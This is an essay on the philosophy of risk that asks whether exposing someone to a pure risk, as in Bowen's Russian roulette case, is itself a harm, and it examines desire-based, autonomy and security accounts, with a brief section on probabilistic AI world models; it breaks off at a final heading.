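# Whether imposing a risk is itself a harm, and what probabilistic world models change

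## What it means to be put at risk when nothing goes wrong

The ethics of risk is the study of actions that might injure other people, such as driving through a town, running a factory beside a river or prescribing a drug with rare side effects. When such an action does cause an injury, it is hard to tell how much we object to the injury and how much to the risk. Philosophers who want to examine the risk on its own therefore imagine cases in which no one is injured.

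In *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, the philosopher Joseph Bowen (2022) describes a case he calls Roulette. A woman named Target is sleeping when her housemate, Shooter, walks in with a revolver, aims it at her and plays a single round of Russian roulette for fun. The hammer falls on an empty chamber, and Shooter never does it again. Bowen assumes that what Shooter did matters morally, and few readers will disagree, but views differ on why. On one view, Shooter harmed Target merely by exposing her to the risk. On another, she wronged Target without harming her. A sceptic might hold that she did neither, and that the episode reflects badly on Shooter but gives Target no complaint.

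The details of the case rule out other explanations. If Shooter confessed over breakfast, Target might lie awake at night, fear another visit whatever Shooter promised, fit a lock to her door, stay with friends or move out. These are widely accepted as harms, and Shooter would be responsible for them, but they would happen only because Target found out about the risk. In Roulette she never does, so she is exposed only to a pure risk, which is a risk of harm that never leads to that harm and that the person exposed to it never learns of.

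### Two accounts of harm

Whether Shooter harmed Target depends partly on what harm is, and two accounts dominate the debate. On the counterfactual account, which Bowen adopts, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off, all things considered, than they would have been without it, where "worse off" means lower in wellbeing. The event need not involve a human agent, so a tree that falls on a walker in a storm harms the walker just as a tree that somebody pushed would. Calling an event a harm also implies no moral judgement, so a person who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

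To apply the account to Roulette, we compare the night when Shooter comes in and the gun clicks without firing to one when Shooter stays in her own room. Target sleeps through both and wakes to the same life, so on this account Shooter did not harm her. But the account leaves open what wellbeing consists of. If a person's life goes worse whenever someone thwarts her wish to be safe, or narrows her choices without her knowledge, Target may be worse off on the first night, and Shooter may have harmed her.

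The counterfactual account has critics on other grounds. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose argument the London School of Economics summarised in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), calls such accounts dominant but argues that they fail in most standard cases, because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Roulette seems less affected by this problem than most cases, since it is fairly clear how Target's night would have gone had Shooter stayed away.

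In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew on an older idea from legal theory that someone harms a person by invading, blocking or thwarting one of that person's interests. A person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, meaning that she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg distinguished welfare interests, in things a person needs whatever her aims, such as health and enough money, from ulterior interests, in long-range goals such as writing a book or raising a family. He noted that "stake" is also a gambling term for the amount a player risks in a wager. In Roulette, Shooter wagered Target's life, but her interests in living, in her health and in whatever she hoped to do next year were all left intact.

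Yet she might also have an interest in other people not gambling with her life. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, grants that people have this interest and that Shooter's kind of act runs contrary to it, but he denies that the act is therefore a harm. He calls the interest in not facing a risk of injury secondary, because it exists only to protect the core interest in not being injured. So Feinberg's account does not by itself settle whether Roulette involves a harm either. A defender of risk-harm (the harm, if there is any, of the exposure itself, whatever happens next) can accept Feinberg's account and argue that safety is a core interest.

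The two accounts can be combined, and Perry recounts that Feinberg did so. Bowen separates the currency of harm, the kind of thing a victim loses, from its measure, the baseline for counting the loss. Interests could be the currency, and the counterfactual comparison could be the measure. Perry prefers a different baseline, how things stood before the event. The two baselines give different results in a Wisconsin case of the 1920s, in which two separate fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Whoever set one of the fires left the owner no worse off on the counterfactual comparison, but harmed the owner on Perry's before-and-after comparison.

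In Roulette, the choice of baseline makes no difference. Target is no worse off than she was before Shooter pulled the trigger, or than she would have been if Shooter had not pulled it. Anyone who thinks Shooter harmed her has to identify some part of her wellbeing, or some interest of hers, that the click itself set back.

### Harming and wronging

To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to that particular person. Ordinary speech doesn't separate harming from wronging, and Feinberg also combined them when he defined the sense of harm that concerns the law. He required, among other things, that the harmful act be faulty, have no excuse or justification, and violate the victim's right. Perry drops these conditions, arguing that anyone who damages another person's interests has harmed her, whether or not they were at fault. On his definition, harming and wronging can each occur without the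 other.

Self-defence can harm someone without wronging him. *In defense of no one* (2025) uses the example of a culpable aggressor whose arm the defender may break. This certainly harms the aggressor, but he has lost his usual right against it, so the defender does not wrong him.

Perry gives a deliberately trivial example of a wrong without harm. A promises B to turn a pirouette at a certain time and place, and then doesn't. B made no plans around it and never finds out whether it happened. A has broken a promise made to B, so B has a grievance if anyone does, but it would be strange to say that B's life went worse. Trespass that does no damage, on land whose owner never hears of it, has the same structure. *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, a companion paper by Bowen (2022), classes Roulette with these cases. Bowen suggests that if Target did find out, she would feel that Shooter had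 wronged *her*, not just that he had behaved badly.

### Risk and probability

Some of the confusion comes from the word "risk". Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical uses. Lung cancer is a risk in the sense of an unwanted event that may or may not occur, and smoking is a risk in the sense of a cause of such an event. Risk can also mean a probability, as in a 50 per cent risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life. Professional risk analysts usually mean an expectation value, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, and decision theorists speak of a choice "under risk" when the person choosing knows the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) observes that most philosophical writing uses the word more loosely, for a state of affairs in which something undesirable may or may not happen. Roulette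 uses "risk" in this looser sense, with probability as the measure of how large the risk is.

Probability has several meanings too. Shooter loads one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver and spins the cylinder. If she knows only how she loaded it, her credence, or degree of belief, that the gun will fire should be one in six. A friend who glimpsed the cartridge stop under the hammer would have a credence close to 1 about the same gun. A frequency is how often something happens over a long run of trials. If Shooter spun the cylinder before each of six thousand trigger pulls, the gun would fire about a thousand times, provided the spin favours no chamber. If the cartridge's weight tended to drag the loaded chamber to the bottom, away from the hammer, the gun would fire less often. Shooter's credence would still be one in six, but that would be too high as an estimate of the frequency.

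Frequencies are one kind of objective probability, meaning a probability fixed by facts outside anyone's mind. Another is chance, the physical tendency of a thing to behave in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. That number seems to be a fact about the atom. Some philosophers also count as objective the probability that the available facts best support, which for Roulette is presumably one in six.

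On a single pull of the trigger, the chance of a shot can differ from its long-run frequency. Once the cylinder has stopped, the cartridge is either under the hammer or not, so the chance is arguably now 0 or 1, while the long-run frequency is still one in six. In everyday speech, whether someone is at risk sometimes depends on facts they don't know. The encyclopedia's entry on risk gives the example of a walker who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. The walker is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. By the same reasoning, Shooter could say that she never put Target at risk, since the chamber was empty all along. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, though philosophers dispute which kind of probability explains why it fails.

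In Hansson's own revolver example, he is searching for mislaid ammunition when he opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. He would then say he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody aimed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse and explain why in terms of probability. People treat highly probable claims as certain when little depends on them, but stop doing so when the stakes rise. Hansson contrasts this habit with the Bayesian ideal, in which a reasoner gives every factual claim a definite probability and never fully believes any of them. He thinks human minds cannot meet this ideal.

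### A risk profile

An AI system can come nearer to that ideal, at least for the outcomes it tracks. A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen. A world model with explicit probabilities lists the possible outcomes of each action the system might take and gives each outcome a probability, with the probabilities for each action adding up to 1. The list for one action is its risk profile. If a shot kills four times in five and wounds otherwise, the risk profile for "pull the trigger" might look like this, with invented scores for the size of each harm.

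| Outcome for Target | Probability | Size of harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chamber, she sleeps on | 25/30 | 0 | 0 |
| The gun fires and wounds her | 1/30 | 50 | 1.67 |
| The gun fires and kills her | 4/30 | 100 | 13.33 |

The right-hand column adds up to an expected harm of 15, against 0 for leaving the room. The probabilities are the system's credences, and whether they match any frequency depends on how good its model of revolvers is. Expected harm is different from risk-harm, though the two are easy to confuse. The 15 is a forecast calculated before anyone acts, and the actual outcome that night was the top row, with a harm of 0. Someone who believes in risk-harm thinks this 0 is too low, because Target lost something even though the chamber was empty.

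### What hangs on the answer

Bowen gives three reasons why it would be convenient if risk were a harm, each based on a role that harm already plays in moral and political theory. One concerns what the state may prohibit. Feinberg held that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. John Stuart Mill went further and allowed society to restrict a person's liberty only where the conduct would harm others. If a pure risk harms nobody, a ban on what Shooter did needs another justification. A legislator could still justify banning the practice because some rounds of roulette kill and nobody can tell in advance which, but that doesn't explain what was wrong with this particular round.

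Many theorists also measure a right's strength by how much violating it would harm its holder, which explains why the right against torture is much stronger than the right against a slap. If we measured Target's right that Shooter not play roulette with her by what she actually suffered, it would have no strength, yet almost everyone thinks it is a strong right.

Defence also poses a problem, because most theories permit defensive force only in proportion to the harm it averts. Suppose a third housemate arrives in time to stop Shooter, but can do so only by injuring her. If the chamber is empty and risk is not a harm, there is no harm to avert. Shooter may then keep her ordinary right against injury, and Bowen notes that, awkwardly, she might be entitled to fight back against Target's rescuer. He does not think these cases prove that risk is harmful, since a theorist who denies it can reply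 to each in other ways. But they do show how much those replies would have to explain.

Courts face the issue when someone seeks damages for a risk. Damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs, often serve to compensate for harm. Perry cites Lord Blackburn's 1880 rule in English law that damages should put the injured party, as nearly as money can, in the position she would have been in without the wrong. Target is already in that position, so the rule gives her nothing. Perry does not think that compensation conceptually requires harm, because the law can also compensate for setbacks to interests that are not harms. On his view, a court could in principle award damages for a pure risk, but it would have to explain what the money was for.

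## The view that risk harms by frustrating the wish to be safe

If Shooter had asked Target beforehand, Target would have refused to take part in the game. She wanted to be safe that night, and for a moment Shooter made her unsafe. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that frustrating such a wish lowers a person's welfare, so risk is a harm even when no injury follows.

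### Finkelstein's argument

Finkelstein adopts Feinberg's account of harm. She holds that people "have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks", and that anyone who inflicts such a risk damages that interest and lowers the victim's baseline welfare. According to the philosopher Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), she argues for this from preferences. Other things being equal, people prefer to have a chance of a benefit and prefer not to have a chance of a harm. Satisfying a person's preference benefits her, and thwarting it harms her. So imposing a chance of injury on someone thwarts her preference and harms her, whether or not the injury follows. Finkelstein takes these chances to be objective probabilities, which she understands as frequencies.

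The words "unwanted" and "legitimate" limit the claim. A climber who chooses a dangerous route for the sake of the danger does not face an unwanted risk. Not every preference is a legitimate interest, either. An essay in the law journal Lex Loci (2013) gives the example of someone who will eat only red food. Finkelstein leaves the question of exactly which interests are legitimate to moral theory, since she thinks the disputes concern borderline cases. Few people would deny that bodily safety is a legitimate interest.

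In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Kritika Maheshwari (2021) calls a view like Finkelstein's a "Constitutive Claim", meaning that the frustrated preference is itself the loss of wellbeing and doesn't need to lead to another one. The victim doesn't have to know about it either. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Orri Stefánsson compares risk to temperature. A hot day can make running unsafe for someone, and a risk to her heart can set back her interest in safety even if she never learns of it.

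Someone can dislike a chance of harm, though, without losing anything by it. In Rowe's summary, a chance of harm thwarts our preference to avoid harm. But Target avoided harm, so the game did not thwart that preference. If Shooter thwarted any preference, it must have been one about the chance itself. For the risk to count as a harm on this view, that preference must matter to Target's welfare apart from anything the chance led to.

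Finkelstein gives the example of choosing between a higher and a lower chance of cancer, where everyone would take the lower. *Lex Loci* suggests that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who rejected risk-harm, would reply that this choice shows that people prefer a less risky life, but not that the higher chance would harm them. Someone who cared only about getting cancer, and not about having been at risk, would make the same choice.

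In *Preferences and Rational Choice*, their introduction to the symposium for which Finkelstein wrote her article, Adler, Finkelstein and Huang (2003) describe being at risk as "an intrinsically dispreferable feature of outcomes". On this view, a person who was exposed to a risk ends up worse off than one who was not, even if both escape injury. Likewise, a person who had a chance of a benefit gained something from the chance even if the benefit never arrived. As they point out, both claims appear to conflict with the traditional economic model of rational choice, in which a person's preferences depend entirely on the actual outcomes she can expect.

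Suppose, with invented numbers, that cancer scores −100 and good health 0. On the traditional model, which compares expected values, a 10 per cent chance of cancer scores −10 and a 5 per cent chance −5. If exposure to risk is itself a loss, staying healthy might instead score −2 after a 10 per cent risk and −1 after a 5 per cent risk. Cancer can still score −100, since Finkelstein holds that the illness absorbs the risk-harm when it comes. The totals are then −11.8 and −5.95. A sensible person would choose the 5 per cent chance under either scoring, so her choice doesn't show which is right.

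The traditional model doesn't rule out Finkelstein's way of scoring. Adler and his co-authors note that it puts no limits on what people may want, so someone who spends the day picking blades of grass instead of earning money need not be irrational. If a person minds having been at risk, an economist could count her exposure as part of the outcome. Whether exposure is a harm then depends on what people actually want and whether getting it is good for them.

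### What people want and what they would want if they knew more

Bowen calls arguments like Finkelstein's the Desire Explanation. It fits most easily with the desire theory of wellbeing, which says a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. It also works on mixed theories, which treat satisfying desires as one good among several. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, can't use it, because Target felt nothing.

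Perry, Matthew Adler and the legal philosopher John Oberdiek have all argued that the explanation fails whichever desires we count. One option is to count people's present desires. Bowen includes among these what a person would say she wanted if asked, so Target can have a desire about Shooter's game while she sleeps. Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one, so the theory doesn't guarantee that risk is a harm. Oberdiek thinks this version of the desire theory is hopeless because we often want things that are bad for us. Bowen illustrates the problem with a man who wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If only his present desires count, his life goes better if he gets the pie.

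The view could instead count the desires he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, since he would then not want the pie. Oberdiek (2012) replies in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that for someone who knows everything, "risk just disappears". A fully informed Target knows which chamber is under the hammer. If it holds the cartridge, she objects to being shot, which is an ordinary outcome harm. If it is empty, she has nothing to object to. The risk itself frustrates none of her informed desires in either case.

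Adler's part in this is a little surprising, since Bowen also lists him among the writers who think risk is a harm. Apparently one can accept the dilemma and still reach Finkelstein's conclusion on other grounds.

Bowen rejects the desire explanation, but he doesn't think the dilemma refutes it. He agrees with Perry that, on this view, a person who doesn't mind a particular risk suffers no harm from it. But anyone who bases wellbeing on desires should expect this, and many philosophers hold the theory because it makes what is good for a person depend on her own attitudes. Giving people more information doesn't change this, since a fully informed person may still prefer the risky option. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the game would not harm Target if she were so unhappy that she didn't care whether Shooter pulled the trigger. Shooter's conduct would hardly be any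 better in that case.

Bowen argues that eating the cherry pie can be good for the man in one respect and still bad for him overall, because it satisfies one of his desires and frustrates many others. In support, Bowen claims that the man's life would go worse if he had the same reaction after eating a pie he never wanted than after eating something he wanted. Bowen doubts that this covers every case. A person might choose one experience over another because he wrongly believes it will be painless, and it's hard to name any desire that his choice satisfies. But such mistakes matter little for Roulette, because Target's wish that nobody aim a revolver at her doesn't rest on a false belief.

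Bowen answers Oberdiek by changing the allergy so that it causes a reaction only half the time. We can tell the man only about his allergy and how often it causes a reaction, or we can also tell him whether it will cause one today. The risk disappears only in the second case. In the first, he knows everything relevant to his decision before he makes it, but he still faces a 50 per cent risk that he may well want to avoid. Similarly, if Target knew that one chamber in six held a cartridge and that Shooter had spun the cylinder, she would be well informed about the game but would still not want to be part of it.

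Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall pointed out to Bowen that, if earlier events fix everything that happens, someone who knew all the facts beforehand could work out the result. Bowen suggests that the theory could use the desires of a reasonably informed person instead of a fully informed one. Oberdiek had already allowed that an account of "sufficiently informed" preferences might leave some room for risk, and he grants in a note that even someone with full knowledge could not predict the outcome of a truly random process.

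A defender of Finkelstein can therefore escape the dilemma, but she must say how much information is enough. That information must include the man's allergy but not where the cartridge stopped in Target's case. Excluding only facts that nobody could know won't achieve this, since a friend might have glimpsed the cartridge. The choice of standard also affects how large a risk Target ran, and so how much she lost.

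The claim that risk disappears under full information also depends on an assumption about why Target wants to be safe. If she wants only not to be shot, she has all she wanted once she learns that the chamber is empty. But if she objects to the gamble itself, she can still object after learning this.

### Wanting safety for its own sake

Bowen's own objection relies on the difference between derivative and non-derivative desires. A person's desire is derivative when she wants something only for the sake of something else, and non-derivative when she wants it for itself. He argues that frustrating a derivative desire doesn't make a life go worse, and that the desire not to be at risk is normally derivative.

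He borrows his first example from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing. He got what he wanted, yet the snow seems to have done him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing.

In a second example, adapted from Derek Parfit, I want to eat the last apple on a tree. In one world the apple is within my reach. In another it hangs higher, so I also want a ladder to reach it, and there is one nearby. I eat the apple in both worlds. If satisfying derivative desires made my life better, I would be better off in the world where the apple was harder to get, because there I satisfied two desires instead of one. That is hard to believe. Bowen concludes that only non-derivative desires count towards wellbeing.

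In both examples someone gets what they wanted, while in Roulette someone doesn't, but the examples can be reversed. Suppose no snow falls, and Dan spends the weekend skiing happily on artificial snow. Or suppose there is no ladder, and a gust of wind drops the apple into my hand. Dan's wish for snow and my wish for a ladder both went unfulfilled, and neither of us lost anything as a result. Target seems to be in the same position. She wanted not to be at risk because she wanted not to be shot, and nobody shot her. Perry's distinction between core and secondary interests gives the same result.

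Finkelstein could reply that people also want safety for its own sake, and her phrase "intrinsically dispreferable" commits her to something like this. Bowen finds it fairly obvious that they don't, but he also offers an argument. Suppose a woman named Bloggs is indifferent between escaping a particular injury and suffering it with compensation that covers the injury, any anxiety beforehand and any general dislike of taking risks. If she still wants not to be at risk of the injury, her desire looks very odd, since neither the injury nor the worry would leave her worse off. Bowen thinks this is because we ordinarily want to avoid risks in order to avoid injuries, and Bloggs no longer has that reason. If people commonly wanted safety for its own sake, he argues, she would not seem strange.

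The argument works best for injuries that money can fully compensate. No payment could make most people indifferent to dying in their sleep, so a defender of risk-harm might suspect that people want safety for its own sake mainly when the danger is grave. But she would need evidence for this, because the wish to go on living already explains why people feel so strongly about grave dangers.

Finkelstein might also say that Bloggs could reasonably resent a housemate who gambled with her fingers, even if the housemate had promised to pay. That seems true, but Bloggs would then be objecting to other people gambling with her. She would have no such complaint about a loose roof tile that posed the same risk and never fell. She may well hold a wish about how other people behave for its own sake, but Finkelstein's thesis is about risk, which is the same in both cases.

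Bowen also argues that the desire explanation fails even if some people do want safety for its own sake. Suppose Shooter plays her game on two sleeping housemates. One wants never to be at risk, as an end in itself, while the other wants to avoid risks because she wants to stay alive. On the desire explanation, the game harms the first housemate but not the second, which Bowen finds very implausible. More importantly, what Shooter did plainly matters morally in both cases. If it mattered because it frustrated a desire and so caused harm, it would not matter in the second case.

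Bowen thinks it begs the question to reply that, under ideal conditions, everybody would or should want safety for its own sake. Defenders of the view also can't say that people want to avoid risks because imposing them is morally significant, since that desire was supposed to explain the significance.

Bowen's case of Bloggs depends on a judgement about which desires seem odd, and a reader who wants safety for its own sake may not share it. Bowen's comparison of the two housemates doesn't need that judgement, but it proves less. It leaves open that risk sometimes harms people who want safety for its own sake, and rules out only that this harm explains what was wrong with Roulette.

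### Zhou's defence

Yan Kai Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since tried to revive the desire-based view, which he describes as widely unpopular. Drawing on recent work, he argues that people exposed to unwanted risks of harm can suffer harm. He also responds to the objection that there is no such thing as risk-harm, which he considers arguably the most formidable, and to the objection that accepting risk-harm has undesirable consequences.

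The view goes back to his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), which treats a risk as the probability that something will happen and harm as a loss of wellbeing. The thesis also adopts the before-and-after baseline that Perry prefers. On this baseline, Target is worse off while Shooter aims the revolver than she was a minute earlier, if being safe was part of her wellbeing. Once the hammer has fallen, she is as safe as she was at the start, so the loss may have lasted only a few seconds. A defender could argue that the loss lasts longer because Target wanted to go through life without anyone putting her in such danger, and nothing can now give her that.

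On Zhou's view, risks harm only people who don't want them, which fits Bowen's reply to Perry. Zhou also claims only that risk can harm. If satisfying desires is good for people, this is true as long as at least one person wants safety for its own sake. Bowen allows that there may be such people, so the two disagree less than they seem to about whether risk is ever a harm.

But both of Bowen's housemates face an unwanted risk, so calling the risk unwanted doesn't answer the objection about derivative desires. To claim that Shooter harmed them both, a defender of the desire-based view must either count derivative desires or show that the wish to be safe is rarely derivative. Counting them brings back the ladder case and its implication that I am better off when the apple is harder to reach. The defender could try to avoid this by counting derivative desires only when they are frustrated, but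 then her view implies that Dan is worse off even though he skis all weekend on artificial snow.

Showing that most people want safety for its own sake looks more promising, because people do care about some things they may never find out about. Many would want a partner to be faithful even if they were certain never to learn otherwise. If people want safety in the same way, Target could lose something she wants for its own sake while she sleeps. But a partner's faithfulness matters because of what the partner does, so wanting it is most like wanting a housemate not to gamble with one's life. The loose tile is a better test because it involves nobody's conduct. If the tile holds through the storm and the people below never hear of it, it is hard to find anything they wanted for its own sake and didn't get.

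## The view that risk harms by reducing autonomy, security or dignity

Bowen introduces another defence of risk-harm with the example of Dan, who stayed at home when snow fell in the mountains. Dan got nothing that he wanted for its own sake, but the snow did give him the option of skiing. Having options may be good for a person even if she never takes them up. If so, losing options may be bad for her even if she never notices, and putting her in danger may be a way of taking options away.

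Oberdiek is the main defender of this idea. He rejected Finkelstein's argument from preferences and developed his own account in a 2009 article, in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, and in a book, *Imposing Risk* (2017). He accepts that a pure risk does no material harm, which for him includes emotional distress as well as injury. But he argues that it can set back a nonmaterial interest in autonomy, and that this is why imposing a risk on someone requires justification. Theorists of negligence usually begin instead by asking which risks are unjustifiable.

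### The hidden trap

Oberdiek takes his idea of autonomy from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people exercise autonomy by choosing and that choosing requires a variety of acceptable options. Bowen turns this into a principle called Adequate Range, under which a choice is autonomous only if the chooser has an adequate range of valuable options. A woman who must either hand over her purse or be shot has two options, but not an adequate range of them.

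Suppose somebody hides a trap on a woodland path. A walker can still step there, but in Oberdiek's words the trap "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option" of doing so. A walker who keeps to the other side has still lost the safe use of this side, whether or not she learns about the trap. If someone laid enough traps, she would have no safe step left. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk likewise closes off things a person could otherwise have done safely. If autonomy is part of what makes a life go well, that person's life goes worse as a result.

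In the 2009 article, he applied the idea to a shooting, in a passage that *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) quotes and criticises. Someone fires at you without your knowledge, and the bullet passes just beside your head. Moving to the left would have killed you, so for a moment you were much less free to move safely than you thought. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has briefly made it unsafe for the people she passed to step into the road.

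An example from John Locke makes it easier to believe that people can lose freedom without noticing. A man wakes in a locked room and, unaware that he can't leave, stays because he enjoys a conversation there. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's book for the online law journal Jotwell, offers this example in Oberdiek's favour before criticising him.

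Oberdiek concedes in a note to the 2012 article that not every risk reduces autonomy. A trap in a remote forest, for example, doesn't reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city. But he also thinks that a person can lose autonomy well before she has only one option left.

### Whether "limiting" is only a metaphor

Another reviewer for Jotwell, the tort scholar Anthony Sebok, objects that talk of limiting options is "metaphorical twice over". Imposing a risk often leaves the victim with as many choices as before and only makes a bad result more likely. Even if a higher chance of failure counts as a loss of autonomy, it is hard to see how the loss lasts once the danger has passed. Sebok imagines pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at a man eating dinner who knows nothing about it. When the hammer falls on an empty chamber, the diner's options go back to what they were.

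Oberdiek has a good answer to the point about timing, because a loss that has ended was still a loss. Locke's man could not leave the room while the door was locked, and unlocking it afterwards doesn't change that. But if the loss lasts only as long as the danger, the diner lost some autonomy for about as long as a hammer takes to fall. A loss that brief hardly seems enough to explain why the act was so serious.

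The point about likelihood is harder to answer. A trap divides a walker's options into safe and unsafe ones, so it makes sense to say that it closes some of them. The revolver does not divide the diner's options this way, because his chance of dying is one in six whether he takes more soup or puts down his spoon. Rowe objects more broadly that a risk, however we interpret the probability, cannot interfere with a person's interests in the way that harm requires.

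Simons describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. Oberdiek could say that all the patient's options are now worse because each comes with a risk of death. But then the risk of death alone explains the harm, and it is unclear what the idea of autonomy adds.

Simons also argues that counting closed options gives the wrong ranking. Suppose a man is sitting in a chair. One attacker fires a gun that will kill him only if he stays still, and another sets a device that will kill him if he moves. The gun closes one option, while the device closes every option except the one he is taking. Yet if he intends to stay seated, the gun is a much more serious threat. Oberdiek could give more weight to the options the man is likely to take, which would rank the gun as the worse threat. But the loss of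 autonomy would then be hard to distinguish from the probability that the man dies.

Bnefsi (2023), in *Ways to Reform the Law*, discusses a related objection from Maheshwari. A severe risk and a slight one can each remove the same single option. If the harm is the loss of that option, the two risks are equally harmful, which is hard to believe.

Simons suspects that the trap example is persuasive partly because the trapper is malicious. He compares a man who lays a trap that has a 10 per cent chance of catching someone with a man who carelessly digs a ditch around a person he hasn't noticed, who then has an 80 per cent chance of falling in. On Oberdiek's account the ditch takes away more autonomy, but most people would feel more strongly about the trap. Oberdiek can reasonably answer that people are reacting to the trapper's character, while the account is about what happens to the victim.

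### Locked doors, sleepers and infants

Bowen's case Two Doors is favourable to the autonomy account. Chooser can go through door A or door B, each of which stands for something valuable. Locker locks door B. Chooser goes through door A and never finds out that B was locked. If Adequate Range is correct, her choice wasn't autonomous, and if autonomy is part of wellbeing, Locker harmed her.

Some philosophers reject Adequate Range, partly because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. A person decides on her own to do something, unaware that a controller would have made her do it if she had hesitated. She had no real alternative, yet the decision seems her own. Bowen sketches a rival view that draws on the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. On this view, a choice is autonomous if it fits the chooser's considered desires about what to want and if lack of an acceptable alternative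 wasn't the only reason she made it. Chooser meets both conditions, because she thought both doors were open and preferred A.

Oberdiek could reply that this is an account of choosing well, while he is concerned with what people are free to do. The man in Locke's example chose to stay in a room, but he was not free to leave because it was locked. Still, the dispute leaves the harm of risk dependent on a contested theory of autonomy, which Bowen counts against Oberdiek's account.

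Ben Colburn pointed out to Bowen that a person who loses one option may still have an adequate range left. Bowen suggests that a defender of the account could instead say that every lost option reduces autonomy to some extent. That change would be awkward for Oberdiek, who thinks a city dweller loses nothing when someone lays a trap in a distant forest.

Two Doors also differs from most risks in that Locker really does lock the door, and the only uncertainty is whether Chooser will try it. If Locker had tossed a coin to decide whether to lock door B, and had left it unlocked because of the result, Chooser would have had two open doors. Roulette is more like the coin toss than the original case. Oberdiek measures risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have, so he might answer that door B was closed in the sense that matters. But it is odd to call a door closed when it would have opened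 if Chooser had tried it.

Target is also asleep and makes no choices while Shooter is in the room. Bowen asks which valuable option Shooter took from her. Killing Target would have removed all her options, but Shooter only risked killing her. Bowen then extends Two Doors so that door A leads to a further choice between A1 and A2, and door B to one between B1 and B2. Locker locks door B, and Chooser goes through door A. Even if Locker made her choice between the doors unfree, her choice between A1 and A2 is still autonomous. Otherwise a single unfree choice would make every later choice in a person's life unfree. In the same way, Target's choices the next morning are as free as they would have been if Shooter had stayed in her own room.

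Oberdiek's best reply borrows the phrase "doings and beings" from the economist Amartya Sen. He thinks that the ways a person chooses to be are as central to autonomy as the things she chooses to do. Sleeping safely in her own bed is a way of being that Target chose when she turned out the light. Bowen allows that Shooter might have stopped that choice from being autonomous, but this seems a strangely mild description of what Shooter did. Placani says much the same about the bullet that passes beside someone's head. If she learned about it, she would care that a person had tried to kill her, and losing the option to move left would seem incidental.

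The account is harder to defend when the victims have no autonomy to lose. Shooter's game would still matter morally if she played it on a baby or on someone in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. Placani adds the example of a person in a coma. Bowen also mentions his dog, whom a kick harms just as it would harm him. On the autonomy account, the gamble harms a healthy adult in a way that it doesn't harm any of these victims.

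Oberdiek could appeal to the baby's future autonomy. He writes of narrowing a person's "open future" and cites an essay by Feinberg on a child's right to one. Bowen answers that killing the baby would deny her an autonomous life, but this baby survives and will go on to have that life. Oberdiek could not make the same appeal for the dog or for a patient who will never recover, because neither has any future autonomy.

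Oberdiek's claim would be safer if it were narrower. In the note about the forest he says that his central point is only that risks *can* diminish autonomy and so *can* be harms, which Bowen's cases don't refute. But he also says that the moral significance of imposing a pure risk lies in the loss of autonomy, and the baby is a clear counterexample to that.

### Depending on luck

The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose 2015 and 2017 papers Bowen discusses, explains the harm as a loss of security. He holds that others harm us if they avoidably make us depend on luck to escape wrongful harm. Target lived because the cylinder stopped where it did, and she would not have needed that luck if Shooter had left her alone. This account fits Roulette more naturally than the trap does, since people can depend on luck while asleep.

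The view also has some intuitive support. Suppose a tenant believes she has a lease, but her landlord could in fact evict her at any time. Even if he never does, and her life looks exactly like that of a neighbour with a valid lease, many people would say the neighbour is better off. Target was insecure for a much shorter time, but Lazar can say that this was the same kind of loss.

Bowen finds three reasons in Lazar's papers for thinking that security is good for people. One is that secure people have peace of mind and can plan ahead. That can't explain the harm of a pure risk, because the victim goes on planning as before. Bowen gives a similar answer to Stephen John, who thinks that risk is harmful because it undermines people's capacity to form reasonable plans. Following Jonathan Herington, Bowen says that a person needs only to *believe* she is safe to enjoy the good of planning. John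 could reply that a plan based on a false belief isn't reasonable, but his account still wouldn't explain how a risk harms a baby, who makes no plans.

Lazar's second reason is that people who depend more on luck have less control over their lives, and so less autonomy. This leaves him open to the objections that Oberdiek faces. Bowen thinks that Maria Ferretti's view, that imposing a risk reduces a person's overall freedom, has similar problems. Lazar also suggests that a person is better off simply because other people are well disposed towards her. Bowen doubts that this is true outside relationships that the person values. Lazar's suggestion would also mean that a risk could be harmful only if someone imposed it.

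Bowen makes a more basic objection in a note. In this debate, security means that a person's wellbeing is safe. If security were part of wellbeing, then part of her wellbeing would be the safety of her wellbeing, which is circular. Lazar could avoid the circle by saying that security is the safety of the *other* parts of wellbeing, such as life and health. But this brings back Perry's complaint that the interest in safety is only secondary. The tenant's case gives some reason to resist Perry, though people may judge it as they do because the landlord has the power to evict her at will, which is more than a probability of eviction.

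### Being someone's target

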